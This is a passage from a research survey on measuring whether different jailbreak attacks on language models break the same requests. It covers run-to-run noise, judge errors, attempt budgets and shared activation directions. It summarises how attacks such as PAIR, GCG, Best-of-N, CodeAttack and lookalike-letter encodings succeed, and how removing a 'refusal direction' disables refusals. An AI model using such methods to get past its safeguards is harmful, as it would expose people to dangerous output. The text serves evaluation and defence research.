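A more basic problem is that the study never reran the same variant for comparison. PAIR's attacking model can write different prompts each time, so a second run of one template may break requests that the first run missed. The authority template broke 24% of requests in one round on Mistral-7B. Three runs would still break 24% if its successes were completely repeatable, or 56% on average (1 − 0.76³) if every request had an independent 24% chance of breaking in each run. The three different templates together broke 48%, which is between these extremes. If three runs of the authority template also broke about 48%, an attacker would gain nothing by switching templates,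 but if they broke only 30%, the other templates would be breaking requests that repeated runs miss.

Rerunning the same prompt can break many more requests. Zhang and colleagues also tested their fixed code prompt against SAGE, a defence that asks the model to assess each request before answering it. On Llama-3.1-8B, a single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time, but 100 attempts broke 67% of requests. The prompt never changed, so differences between prompts cannot explain the increase.

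Researchers who save the results of repeated runs can calculate this comparison without running the attack again. If an attack succeeded on a request in k of M saved runs, the chance that N of those runs, chosen at random, include at least one success is

1 − C(M − k, N) ÷ C(M, N),

where C(M, N) is the number of ways to choose N items from M. With five successes in 20 runs, for example, three runs would include at least one success 60% of the time. Averaging this chance over all requests gives the expected union for N runs of the same attack, which researchers can set against the union of N different attacks.

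Six of the bijection configurations leave every letter unchanged and differ only in the number of examples. Together they broke 95% of requests on Mistral-7B, compared with 81% for the best single configuration. On Qwen3-0.6B, the figures were 83% and 52%. Either the number of examples strongly affects which requests break, or much of the gap is ordinary variation between runs.

Union coverage is still a reasonable measure of exposure, because an attacker who can try nine configurations benefits from every additional success, whether it comes from a different template or from luck. But a large union is weak evidence that the configurations exploit different weaknesses.

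### Some requests are easier for every attack

Attacks that work in different ways may all succeed on weakly guarded requests, so overlap above chance does not show that they exploit the same weakness.

Suppose half the requests in a test are easy and half are hard, and each attack independently breaks an easy request with probability 0.8 and a hard one with probability 0.2. Each attack then has an ASR of 50%. Two attacks both succeed on 34% of requests on average, because (0.8² + 0.2²) ÷ 2 = 0.34, compared with 25% if their successes were unrelated. Phi is 0.36 and the Jaccard index is 0.52, although only the difficulty of the requests links the attacks. At least one of three such attacks succeeds on 74% of requests, compared with 87.5% if their successes were unrelated. Shared difficulty could therefore explain why the unions for PAIR and bijection learning fell below the calculated figures.

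More generally, if p and q are the two attacks' chances of success on a given request, and their runs do not affect each other, then

expected share that both break = (average p × average q) + covariance of p and q.

The covariance is positive when both attacks tend to do better on the same requests, whatever the reason.

Hughes and colleagues found evidence in their Best-of-N experiments that the same requests tend to be hard to break on different models. For each of 159 HarmBench requests, they counted how many perturbed versions they had to try before one worked, and ranked the requests by that count. Requests that never broke tied for last place. They then compared the rankings from separate runs on different models using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was between 0.6 and 0.8 for most pairs of models. It was only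 0.3 to 0.5 between the other models and a version of Llama 3 with circuit breaking, a defence that disrupts the model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful content.

The number of attempts needed varied between models much more than the order of difficulty did. A request might take ten attempts on one model and a thousand on another, even if it was among the easier requests to jailbreak on both. Hughes and colleagues conclude that some requests are inherently harder to jailbreak whatever the model. However, they used only one attack, so a request that was hard to jailbreak with Best-of-N might not be hard with a role-play or a cipher. Very short requests, for instance, might be easier to understand than longer ones after random scrambling, which would not help an attack that leaves the wording alone.

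### Removing the effect of difficulty

One way to separate difficulty from more specific overlap is to estimate how well each attack should do on each request if only the attack's average strength and the request's average difficulty mattered. The simplest version adds the two effects:

success rate = overall average + attack effect + request effect + remainder.

The remainder is the effect of the particular combination of attack and request. In this invented example, each cell gives the observed success rate, followed in brackets by the rate predicted from the two averages.

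| | Request 1 | Request 2 | Request 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 90% (80%) | 60% (60%) | 30% (40%) | 60% |
| Attack B | 80% (70%) | 50% (50%) | 20% (30%) | 50% |
| Attack C | 40% (60%) | 40% (40%) | 40% (20%) | 40% |
| Average | 70% | 50% | 30% | 50% |

Attack A averages 10 points above the overall 50%, and request 1 averages 20 points above it, so the prediction for A on request 1 is 80%. The observed value is 90%, which leaves a remainder of 10 points. A and B have identical remainders (+10, 0 and −10), which might suggest that they have something in common that the difficulty of the requests doesn't explain.

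With only three attacks, however, C alone could produce this result. The remainders for each request add up to zero, so when C does unusually badly on request 1, A and B must appear to do unusually well. The problem is worst with two attacks, because their remainders are always exact opposites. Researchers therefore need to use many attacks or estimate each request's difficulty from attacks outside the pair they are comparing.

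In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) used this method on a larger scale. They took 1,212 jailbreak prompts from HarmBench, each of which places one of 300 requests in one of 91 handwritten templates. They sampled 20 answers to every prompt, measured how often the model did not refuse, and estimated the template and request effects by least squares. They wanted to compare models, and the prompts are poorly suited to comparing templates because the average template appears with only about 13 of the 300 requests. If the pairing were random, two templates would share fewer than one request on average.

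Adding effects can also produce impossible predictions. If the overall average is 50%, an attack 40 points above average and a request 30 points above average give a predicted rate of 120%. Item response theory, which psychologists developed to analyse exams, avoids this problem by converting the difference between ability and difficulty into a probability. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) applied it to HarmBench with models as the exam candidates. For overlap, attacks could take the candidates' place:

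chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s(θ − b))).

Here θ is the attack's strength, b is the request's difficulty, and s is how sharply the request separates strong attacks from weak ones. Researchers could check whether two attacks succeed on the same requests more often than expected from their fitted strengths and the requests' difficulties.

Both methods can remove too much overlap. If every attack in a study exploits the same weakness, and that weakness affects some requests more than others, the adjustment will count its effect as request difficulty. The attacks might then show no remaining overlap even though they all work for the same reason. Overlap that remains after the adjustment is evidence of something specific to the pair of attacks, but a lack of it does not show that the attacks have different causes.

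### Evidence across attack families

No published study appears to report the overlap for every pair of attacks across several families, although researchers often collect the data needed to do so. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks, including translation, persuasion, GCG and PAIR, on the same 50 requests but published only each attack's success rate, which can leave the overlap uncertain. On Qwen3-8B, a fictional-scenario attack succeeded on 50% of requests and AutoDAN on 46% under StrongREJECT criteria, so the share that both broke could be anywhere from 0% to 46%. On Vicuna, a persuasion attack broke all 50 requests, so it broke every request that any other attack did.

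The students' attacks in the study by Giarrusso and colleagues provide a little evidence about tasks rather than individual requests. Among techniques used on their own, only placing the request in a harmless-looking context succeeded at least once on all nine tasks. But students also used it most often, in 51 dialogues, which gave it more chances to succeed.

*Compositional Jailbreaking* (Bugnot, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applied all 132 ordered pairs of 12 simple transformations to 520 requests and tested the results on three models. Most combinations did no better than the stronger of their two components, and some did worse. This does not mean that the components break the same requests, because attacks combined in one prompt can interfere with each other. For example, a translation may garble a role-play even if the two attacks would succeed on entirely different requests when used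 separately. When two attacks are run separately, the share of requests broken by at least one of them can't be lower than the stronger attack's ASR.

*Blind, Not Weak* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a cross-family result. It tested 11 attacks on the same 100 HarmBench requests against Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model that reads both text and images. All of the attacks disguise the request, so they cover only part of the range of jailbreaks. Five rewrite it as text, for example in formal logic, Classical Chinese or computer code, and six place it in an image.

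Without any defence, attack success rates ranged from 1% for Base64 to 59% for CodeAttack, which embeds the request in a program for the model to complete. Together, the 11 attacks broke 89% of requests. If they had succeeded independently of one another, they would have broken about 97.5% (calculated from the published rates), so they overlapped more than chance predicts. Eight of the attacks broke only requests that at least one other attack also broke.

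According to the published figures, CodeAttack broke 59 requests, 17 of which no other attack broke, so it shared 42 with the other ten attacks. All eleven attacks together broke 89 requests, so the other ten broke 72 between them. If CodeAttack were unrelated to that group, the expected overlap would be 42.5 requests, close to the actual 42. If the ten were unrelated to one another, they would have broken about 94 requests rather than 72. The excess overlap therefore seems to lie among those ten, six of which present the request in an image.

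The same calculation gives a similar result when WildGuard, a classifier, blocks prompts it labels harmful before they reach the model. CodeAttack and the other ten attacks then had 26 broken requests in common, compared with 26.1 expected by chance. Both calculations used the same requests and the same model, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

If the same requests were harder for every attack, CodeAttack should have overlapped with the others more than chance predicts. The result suggests that, on this model, requests that were hard for the other attacks were not especially hard for CodeAttack. But with only 100 requests, the comparison could easily miss a modest amount of shared difficulty. Because it treats the other ten attacks as a group, it also would not show whether CodeAttack overlaps strongly with some of them and less than chance with others.

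Luck probably affects this union less than the one for PAIR, because Zhang and colleagues had the model choose its most likely next token at every step instead of sampling. But when they repeated their tests of guarded versions of this model twice, the share of requests that at least one attack broke still changed by up to 8 percentage points.

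## How repeated runs, judges and attempt budgets distort measured overlap

Two runs of the same attack rarely succeed on exactly the same requests. Two different attacks will therefore overlap imperfectly even if they exploit the same weakness, so a low overlap means little until researchers know how much of the mismatch is due to chance.

### How much an attack overlaps with itself

Suppose an attack has a 50% chance of breaking each request, and a researcher runs it twice. Both runs break a given request with probability 0.25, and at least one does with probability 0.75, so the expected Jaccard index is about one third (0.25 ÷ 0.75). A reader who saw that value for two different attacks might conclude that they mostly exploit different weaknesses, even though two runs of the same attack can produce it.

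Real attacks work better on some requests than on others, which makes repeated runs agree more. All four attacks in the table have an attack success rate (ASR) of 50%.

| Chance of success on each request | Expected Jaccard between two runs | Expected phi between two runs |
|---|---|---|
| 50% on every request | 0.33 | 0 |
| 80% on half, 20% on the rest | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| 95% on half, 5% on the rest | 0.83 | 0.81 |
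| 100% on half, 0% on the rest | 1 | 1 |

Measured overlap also depends on the ASR. If every request has the same chance p of success, the expected Jaccard index is about p ÷ (2 − p), which is 0.05 when p is 10% and 0.82 when p is 90%.

A researcher can run attacks A and B twice each and compare the overlap between A and B with the overlap between the two runs of each attack. If A overlaps with B about as much as each attack overlaps with its own second run, the results are not evidence that A and B succeed on different requests.

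### Where the variation comes from

Four things can change the outcome of an attack on a request, even if the model's weights and system prompt stay the same.

| Source | What changes | How to observe it |
|---|---|---|
| The attack's search | The jailbreak prompt, for example because PAIR's attacking model writes a different one | Run the attack again from the start |
| The model's sampling | The answer to a fixed prompt | Submit one saved prompt several times |
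| Hardware effects | The answer to a fixed prompt, even with sampling switched off | Resubmit the prompt at temperature 0 |
| The judge | The grade for a fixed answer | Grade one saved answer several times |

Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely one, a method called greedy decoding, but even then the same prompt often gets different answers. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. That order can depend on which other prompts the hardware is processing at the same time. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then diverge.

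Commercial models can also give different outputs when the same prompt is repeated. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) sent 20 harmless prompts to two Claude models ten times each at temperature 0. They report exact-match rates of 98.5% for Haiku 4.5 and 58.5% for Sonnet 4.6.

A researcher can separate the sources of variation in measured overlap by repeating progressively more of the experiment. Regrading saved answers shows the judge's variation alone, resubmitting saved prompts adds variation in the model's answers, and rerunning the whole attack adds variation in the search. An overlap figure based on one run of each attack includes all three kinds of variation.

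### How much noise researchers have measured

The largest of these tests used plain requests. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request once with each of five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled the 70,080 answers as refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The table shows the share of requests whose five answers did not all get the same label.

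| Model | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% |

A single differing label among five counts as a flip, so a single answer is more reliable than one might conclude from these figures. Using a different judge, Larsen found that the label of a single Llama 3.1 8B answer matched the majority label of the five in 98.7% of cases at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1.0. These agreement rates are slightly inflated because the single answer was one of the five.

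Labeling answers in three categories also produces more flips than labeling them as success or failure. Across all 20 answers to each request, 24.9% of requests flipped on average. The share fell to 17.8% when Larsen merged partial compliance with full compliance, and to 11.4% when he merged partial compliance with refusal.

Some of the flips at temperature 0 came from the judge. Qwen 2.5 gave the same answer all five times, character for character, on 154 requests, but the judge still gave mixed labels on nine of them. For Llama, this happened on only one of 643 such requests. The judge ran at temperature 1.0, which probably contributed.

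The noise also varied by topic. Of the 112 requests for copyrighted text, 89% were unstable by Larsen's definition, meaning fewer than 16 of the 20 answers shared a label. None of the 15 requests about self-harm were unstable. Two runs on a test set full of borderline requests will therefore agree less than two runs on a set that the model almost always refuses.

Larsen did not test jailbreaks, which may be much less repeatable. In support of this, Hughes and colleagues found that successful Best-of-N prompts worked again about 20% of the time, although part of that drop occurred because they chose prompts that had already succeeded once.

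Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, measured repeatability on encoded prompts. They tested four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones with matching themes, both plain and disguised, for example by replacing Latin letters with identical-looking Cyrillic ones. When they reran the same conditions, only 12–58% of answers were identical, even though the models used greedy decoding, and 1.0–4.3% of refusal verdicts flipped. The researchers attribute this to differences in which prompts the hardware processed together.

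These flips nearly cancelled out, so the gap between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests moved by only 0.01 to 0.06 between runs. But noise that barely changes an ASR can still change which requests an attack succeeds on, and this can have a large effect on overlap, especially when the attack seldom succeeds. Suppose an attack succeeds on six of 100 requests, and a second run loses two of those successes and gains two new ones. Only 4% of the verdicts have flipped and the ASR is still 6%, but the Jaccard index between the two runs is 0.5.

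Monteuuis and colleagues tested noise in jailbreaks by comparing the usual success rule, which requires one harmful verdict, with a rule that requires ten in a row. They ran Best-of-N, PAIR, TAP and Crescendo on five models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The judges were two sizes of Llama Guard, a model that labels content as safe or harmful. The stricter rule lowered ASR by 12 to 24 percentage points across 11 combinations of attack, model and judge. PAIR's ASR, for example, fell from 96% to 80%.

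The judge's temperature accounted for this drop. At judge temperature 0, requiring ten verdicts gave the same ASR as requiring one. At judge temperature 1.0, the ten-verdict ASR was 15 to 54 points lower than at temperature 0, with the largest drop for Crescendo, from 86% to 32%.

Requiring ten harmful verdicts in a row is a very strict standard. If a judge correctly labels a harmful answer 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, the answer has only a 60% chance of being labeled harmful all ten times (0.95¹⁰). The drop in measured attack success under this standard therefore does not by itself support the conclusion by Monteuuis and colleagues that a single verdict overstates success. A majority vote would reduce random errors in both directions.

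The sizes of these effects are also uncertain. The results section describes an evaluation set of 10 requests, so one changed outcome moves a run's ASR by 10 points. An appendix instead bases its confidence intervals on 1,000 requests, although the requests came from JailbreakBench, which has only 100 harmful ones. The paper is also inconsistent about the effect of the judge's temperature. Its introduction says that raising the temperature inflates the one-verdict ASR by up to 54 points, while the results describe a fall of that size under the ten-verdict rule. The study is good evidence that a randomised judge adds noise, but not of how much it adds in general.

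### Correcting a correlation for noise

Psychologists developed a correction for this problem in the early twentieth century, because exam marks also vary by chance. It applies to the correlation between two attacks' success rates across requests.

Let x be attack A's observed success rate on a request over several runs. It equals the attack's underlying chance of success, t, plus a random error, e. If the errors are unrelated to t, then

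variance of x = variance of t + variance of e.

Reliability is the share of the observed variance that comes from real differences between requests:

reliability = variance of t ÷ variance of x.

It is also the expected correlation between two independent sets of runs of the same size, since both sets reflect the same underlying chances but have different errors.

To estimate it, a researcher divides the runs at random into two halves, calculates each request's success rate in each half, and correlates the two sets of rates. The result, h, is called the split-half reliability. With ten runs, however, h describes the reliability of only five. Averaging twice as many runs halves the variance of the error. In each half, the ratio of error variance to real variance is (1 − h) ÷ h, so for all the runs together it is (1 − h) ÷ 2h. This gives the Spearman–Brown formula:

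reliability of all runs = 1 ÷ (1 + (1 − h) ÷ 2h) = 2h ÷ (1 + h).

The last step uses the reliabilities of both attacks. If A's errors are unrelated to B's, noise does not change the covariance between their success rates on average, but it does increase the variance of each. The observed correlation is therefore too small by a factor of √(reliability of A × reliability of B), and dividing by that factor corrects it:

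corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of A × reliability of B).

Suppose the two halves of A's runs correlate at 0.43, and so do the two halves of B's. Each attack's reliability is then 2 × 0.43 ÷ 1.43, or about 0.6. If the observed correlation between A and B is 0.45, the corrected value is 0.45 ÷ √(0.6 × 0.6) = 0.75. With reliabilities this low, two attacks with identical underlying chances of success would correlate at only about 0.6.

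The same correction works for phi when each attack has a single success or failure per request. The reliability of one run is then the phi between two runs of the same attack. The Jaccard index has no equally simple correction, so the best reference point is the overlap between two runs of the same attack.

The correction can fail in several ways:

- The two attacks share errors. If a judge always misgrades answers to certain requests, the mistakes recur in every run, so the calculation treats them as real differences between requests. The correction then makes the false overlap larger.
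- The repeated runs leave out a source of noise. A researcher might find one GCG suffix for each request and sample ten answers to it. The reliability then covers the model's sampling but not the search, which might have found a suffix that works better or worse. It will be too high and the correction too small.
- The reliabilities are low. With an observed correlation of 0.45 and reliabilities of 0.2 and 0.5, the corrected value is 1.42, which is impossible for a correlation.
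- The attack has the same chance of success on every request. Its reliability is then zero, and there is no pattern to correlate.

The correction also increases uncertainty. With 100 requests, an observed correlation of 0.45 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.28 to 0.59. Dividing by 0.6 widens the interval to between 0.46 and 0.99, even if the reliabilities are known exactly. The correction also doesn't show why two attacks succeed on the same requests. A corrected value of 0.75 could come entirely from some requests being easier for every attack.

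### Why "attack stability" does not measure repeatability

In *SoK*, Xu and colleagues propose the Security Cube, a framework for evaluating attacks and defences. Under its attack stability measure, an attack scores as unstable if its success rate varies widely across requests.

Despite its name, the measure can score less repeatable attacks as more stable. An attack that always works on half the requests and never on the rest gives the same result on every run, but it has the largest possible spread, a standard deviation of 0.5, so it scores as highly unstable. An attack with a 50% chance on every request has no spread and scores as perfectly stable, although two runs have an expected Jaccard index of only one third.

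This happens because, for a single attempt at each request, the total variance depends only on the ASR and has two parts:

ASR × (1 − ASR) = variance of p across requests + average of p(1 − p),

where p is the attack's chance of success on a request. The variance of p reflects differences between requests, and the average of p(1 − p) reflects luck. At a given ASR, a wider spread leaves less room for luck. The reliability of a single run is the variance of p divided by ASR × (1 − ASR), so among attacks with the same ASR, the one with the widest spread is the most repeatable.

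The ASR also limits the standard deviation. An attack with an ASR of 98% can have a standard deviation of at most 0.14, so nearly every very strong attack will look stable. The measure is still useful for showing whether an attack works evenly across requests or only on some of them. "Evenness" would be a better name for it, because researchers can only measure repeatability by repeating the attack.

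### How judges create false overlap and false difference

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. Conceptual coherence requires the two rates to measure the same quantity, such as success within the same number of attempts. Measurement validity requires each rate to measure that quantity accurately. Their argument concerns average success rates, but measuring overlap is even more demanding because it depends on the verdict for each request.

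A judge can make two kinds of error, missing real successes and crediting failures. Chouldechova and colleagues express their combined effect as

expected ASR = (share of real successes that the judge detects × true ASR) + (share of failures that the judge credits × (1 − true ASR)).

In their example, two models both have a true ASR of 50%, and the judge grades 80% of each model's answers correctly. The measured ASRs are still 46% and 60%, because the judge tends to make different kinds of mistakes on the two models. The same can happen when comparing two attacks. For instance, gibberish suffixes may lead a model to give confused answers that a judge mistakes for harmful ones.

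Random errors usually make overlap look smaller. Suppose two attacks break the same 50 of 100 requests, and the judge independently misses 20% of each attack's successes. It will credit each attack with about 40 requests, about 32 of them shared, so the Jaccard index falls from 1 to about 0.67. Errors tied to particular requests have the opposite effect. If two attacks each break ten requests, with none in common, and the judge wrongly credits both with the same ten others, the index rises from 0 to 0.33.

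The judging method can greatly change an attack's measured success rate. Nguyen and colleagues measured a 96.0% success rate for translation attacks when they searched answers for refusal phrases, but 2.7% when a model judged the answers by the StrongREJECT criteria. Of the 50 Vicuna answers they reviewed, 31 had only translated the request back into English, which contains no refusal phrase but does not help an attacker.

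On that model, translation and AutoDAN both succeeded on all 50 requests according to the search for refusal phrases, so their Jaccard index was 1. According to the model judge, translation succeeded on three requests and AutoDAN on 32, so the index could be at most 0.09.

A judge can also hide overlap. Nguyen and colleagues tested a third judge, a classifier trained on human preferences between answers. It counted no successes in 150 cases for DeepInception, an attack that uses nested fiction, while the model judge counted 56. Under the classifier, DeepInception would therefore show no overlap with any other attack. The disagreement does not establish which judge was right, and nobody had checked the model judge against human labels for these attacks. Zhang and colleagues report in *Depth, Not Breadth* that two judges' success rates for their code prompt differed by up to 40 points, in both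 directions.

Requests can cause false overlap if a model answers them without any attack. Chouldechova and colleagues criticise the 160 requests that Chu and colleagues used, some of which only ask for tips on using adult dating apps or how paid websites work. They judge that only one of the ten requests about political activities clearly violates OpenAI's policy. In Chu and colleagues' tests, models answered 31–52% of all 160 requests without an attack.

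Suppose a model answers 30 of 100 requests without an attack and refuses the other 70, and two unrelated attacks each succeed on 20 of those 70. If the 30 easy requests also count as successes for both attacks, the attacks share about 36 of their 50 successes each, with a Jaccard index of 0.56 and a phi of 0.43. Among the 70 refused requests alone, the Jaccard index is 0.17 and phi is zero. Researchers can avoid this inflation by testing every request without an attack first and reporting overlap separately for those the model refuses.

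Harmless requests can also be used to test a judge, since no answer to them should count as a successful attack. In Zhang and colleagues' study of encoded prompts, a judge meant to detect jailbreaks counted 61–70% of the answers to plain, harmless requests as successful. It was mostly detecting whether the model had answered, and the researchers discarded its results.

They instructed their refusal judge to count an answer as a refusal if it only repeated the request. In a test, the judge labelled all 1,500 items containing only encoded text as refusals. It would therefore record shared refusals for two ciphers when a model had merely copied out the encoded text.

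An attack can also fail because of the text that introduces it rather than its main tactic. Llama-3.1-8B refused 10% of the harmless requests in plain form. It refused 83% when the requests were still readable but came with the text that introduces the encoding, and 99% when they were also written in lookalike letters. Two encodings with similar introductions might therefore fail together on this model because of the introductions, not because the model handles both encodings the same way.

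### Unequal numbers of attempts

Comparing ASRs based on one attempt with ASRs based on hundreds violates conceptual coherence. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a 2023 paper that reported ASRs of 89% for Generation Exploitation, which varies how the model samples its answers, and 31% for GCG. Generation Exploitation had 392 answers per request, while GCG had only one. If each answer has just a 1% chance of being harmful, 392 independent answers will include at least one harmful answer 98% of the time.

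When they repeated part of that experiment on two Llama 2 models with 100 requests, the single-attempt ASR stayed near 20% for most sampling settings, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 attempts rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed on any one attempt, but more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one. Two settings with the same single-attempt ASR can therefore lead to success on quite different numbers of requests over many attempts.

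A single attempt mainly finds requests on which an attack is likely to work, while many attempts also find those on which it works only occasionally. Even an attack compared with itself can show almost any level of overlap depending on the number of attempts, for example if it has a 10% chance of success per attempt on half the requests and no chance on the rest.

| Attempts in run 1 | Attempts in run 2 | Expected Jaccard | Expected phi |
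|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 50 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The high figure in the last row is correct because the attack works on the same half each time. But many attempts can also hide a real difference between attacks. Suppose attack A succeeds 20% of the time on half the requests and 5% of the time on the rest, while attack B does the reverse. With one attempt per request, they share fewer successes than expected by chance. With 100 attempts per request, each succeeds on more than 99% of requests, so they appear to overlap almost completely.

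Nguyen and colleagues reversed the ranking of two attacks on Vicuna by changing how many attempts each could make. With one attempt per request, DeepInception succeeded on 32% of requests. A rewriting attack, which repeatedly rephrases the request, had five separate searches of up to five rounds each and succeeded on 64%. The researchers then allowed DeepInception five answers per request and limited the rewriting attack to a single search of up to five rounds. DeepInception's success rate rose to 66%, and the rewriting attack's fell to 16%.

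The number of attempts does not fully explain the reversal, because the rewriting method also went from five starting points to one. Each rewritten prompt depends on the ones before it, so one search of five rounds explores less varied wording than five searches of one round. Some of the change may also be due to chance, since the test used only 50 requests and the whole experiment was not repeated.

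Repeated plain requests make a useful baseline. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 each of 50 unchanged requests 100 times. At least one answer succeeded for 50% of the requests according to a model judge, and for about 42% according to an informal manual review. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 answers from the same model, at a high temperature, to each of Chu and colleagues' 160 plain requests. At least one answer succeeded for 83% of them. The best of the 17 jailbreaks that Chu and colleagues tested on that model scored 88%, although with a different judge.

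If two attacks succeed on largely the same requests as repeating the request unchanged does, their overlap may have little to do with what either attack adds.

### Early stopping and identical attempts

Judge errors accumulate over repeated attempts. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if a judge wrongly marks 1% of failed answers as successful, and its errors are independent, an attack that never works would be counted as succeeding on 39.5% of requests after 50 attempts. Two such attacks would have an expected Jaccard index of about 0.25. Checking the judge on single answers would not reveal how serious this problem is.

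Many attacks stop as soon as a judge reports a success, which saves time but leaves fewer results for measuring overlap. If an attack stops after succeeding on its second attempt, we don't know whether it would have succeeded on the next eight. Dividing successes by attempts for each request then overstates the success rate on average. For a request with a 50% chance of success per attempt, the calculated rate averages 69%, because a success on the first attempt counts as 100% and no later failures lower it.

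Early stopping also makes an attack's result depend on the judge that guides it. If that judge wrongly reports a success, the search ends, and a stricter final judge may record a failure on a request that a few more attempts would have broken. Another attack that keeps going may succeed on that request, which creates a false difference between the two attacks. Using the same judge to guide two attacks and grade their results can create false overlap, since both searches will tend to find answers that it wrongly accepts. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, the model that gave the final StrongREJECT scores also judged PAIR's attempts and wrote the persuasive prompts for another attack.

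Researchers can measure overlap better if they make a fixed number of attempts on every request and save every prompt, answer and verdict. They can then work out the results for fewer attempts and regrade all the answers with a different judge.

Attempts also have to be separate. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang and colleagues found that 100 attempts with their code prompt were effectively one attempt repeated. The prompt never changed, and the model ran at temperature 0 with a fixed seed, so only hardware effects could change the answer. They turned on sampling and reran all the experiments.

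This kind of mistake can distort overlap in both directions. Best-of-N would have had 100 different prompts while the code prompt effectively had one attempt, so the two might appear to break different requests only because one had more chances. The repeated results would also agree almost perfectly, so their estimated reliability would be close to 1 and the correction for noise would have almost no effect.

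As a simple check, Zhang and colleagues recommend dividing the number of distinct answers to each request by the number of attempts. After the repair, the median ratio in their main experiments was between 0.97 and 1.00. A low ratio does not always indicate a mistake, because a filter that blocks a request may return the same refusal every time. Hardware effects alone can also change a few words without changing whether the model complies, so a high ratio is not conclusive.

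## Evidence that different attacks share an internal mechanism

Two attacks can succeed on the same requests for different reasons, so researchers have also looked for a change in model activations that many attacks share. Most of this work builds on a 2024 finding about refusal.

### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests through each model and recorded activations just after the end of the request, where the chat format signals that the model should answer. At each layer and token position they calculated

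r = average activation on harmful requests − average activation on harmless requests.

This gave many candidate directions. They kept the one whose removal reduced refusal most on a separate set of requests, provided adding it caused refusal and removing it barely affected responses to harmless requests. They call it the refusal direction because of this effect, but acknowledge that it might represent something else, such as harm or danger.

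To strengthen refusal, the researchers added r to the model's activations. To remove the direction from an activation x, they calculated

x − (r̂ · x) r̂,

where r̂ is r scaled to length 1 and r̂ · x is how far x extends along it. Without any intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Removing the direction largely stopped them from refusing, and adding it made them refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the benefits of yoga because yoga might be dangerous. Removal left most other abilities intact: the largest model in each of the five families changed by at most 1.5 percentage points on tests of knowledge, science and mathematics.

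The default system prompt made the effect much weaker on the Llama 2 models. A permanent version of the change gave Llama 2 7B an ASR of 79.9% without that prompt, but only 22.6% with it. The system prompt made much less difference on the Qwen models. Qwen 7B had an ASR of 74.8% without it and 79.2% with it.

Arditi and colleagues also tested a GCG-style optimised suffix on Qwen 1.8B. Activations on harmful requests still pointed strongly along the refusal direction with a random suffix, but resembled activations on harmless requests with the optimised one. Attention heads carry information between tokens, and the optimised suffix shifted the attention of the heads that contribute most to the refusal direction from the request to the suffix. The test covered only one suffix on one small model, so it is weak evidence about other attacks.

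Later work complicates the idea of a single refusal direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found distinct directions for 11 categories of refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that a model's recognition of harm is separate from its decision to refuse.

### Comparing jailbreak vectors

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, looked for a common change across many attacks. The first version, from 2024, covered only Vicuna 13B. The final one covers seven models: two sizes of Vicuna, Qwen1.5 14B, MPT 7B and three Llama models, none with more than 14 billion parameters.

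They collected 26 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests, mostly from Wei and colleagues. They left out Base64 and multi-turn attacks, so the results say little about ciphers or gradual escalation. For each type of attack they calculated a jailbreak vector:

v = average of (activation with the attack − activation without it).

The average covered 282 requests and used the activation from a middle layer at the end of the instruction. Ball and colleagues built these vectors mainly for attacks that worked, which gave 13 on each Vicuna model, 12 on Qwen and 14 on MPT. Most attacks failed on the Llama models, leaving only two or three vectors for each.

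The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. On Vicuna, Qwen and MPT, every pair of jailbreak vectors had a positive cosine similarity, and the average for each model was between 0.49 and 0.66.

These averages are weaker evidence than they look, because every vector starts from the same point, the average activation on plain requests. If that point and the average activations for two attacks formed an equilateral triangle, the two vectors would have a cosine similarity of 0.5 even if the attacks had nothing else in common.

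Ball and colleagues included two control vectors, one for happiness and one for translating requests into Italian, which rarely worked as an attack. Both were much less similar to the jailbreak vectors, although the difference was smaller on MPT. The Italian vector starts from the same plain requests, so sharing a starting point does not guarantee high similarity. But a translated request is still a short, plain question, whereas many of the attacks surround the request with instructions, and the jailbreak vectors might partly reflect those instructions.

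Failed attacks with similar wording would be a better control. On Vicuna 13B, for instance, refusal suppression succeeded on 83.5% of requests, and a version with its rules reversed succeeded on 4.8%. If both versions produced similar vectors, the similarity would have little to do with what makes an attack succeed.

### Blocking one attack with another's vector

Ball and colleagues next tested whether a vector from one attack could stop another attack. They took 20 successful prompts of each type that they had not used to build that type's vector. They then subtracted one vector at a time from the model's activations as it answered. All the vectors had the same length. For the Llama models, they had only 37 or 50 prompts in total.

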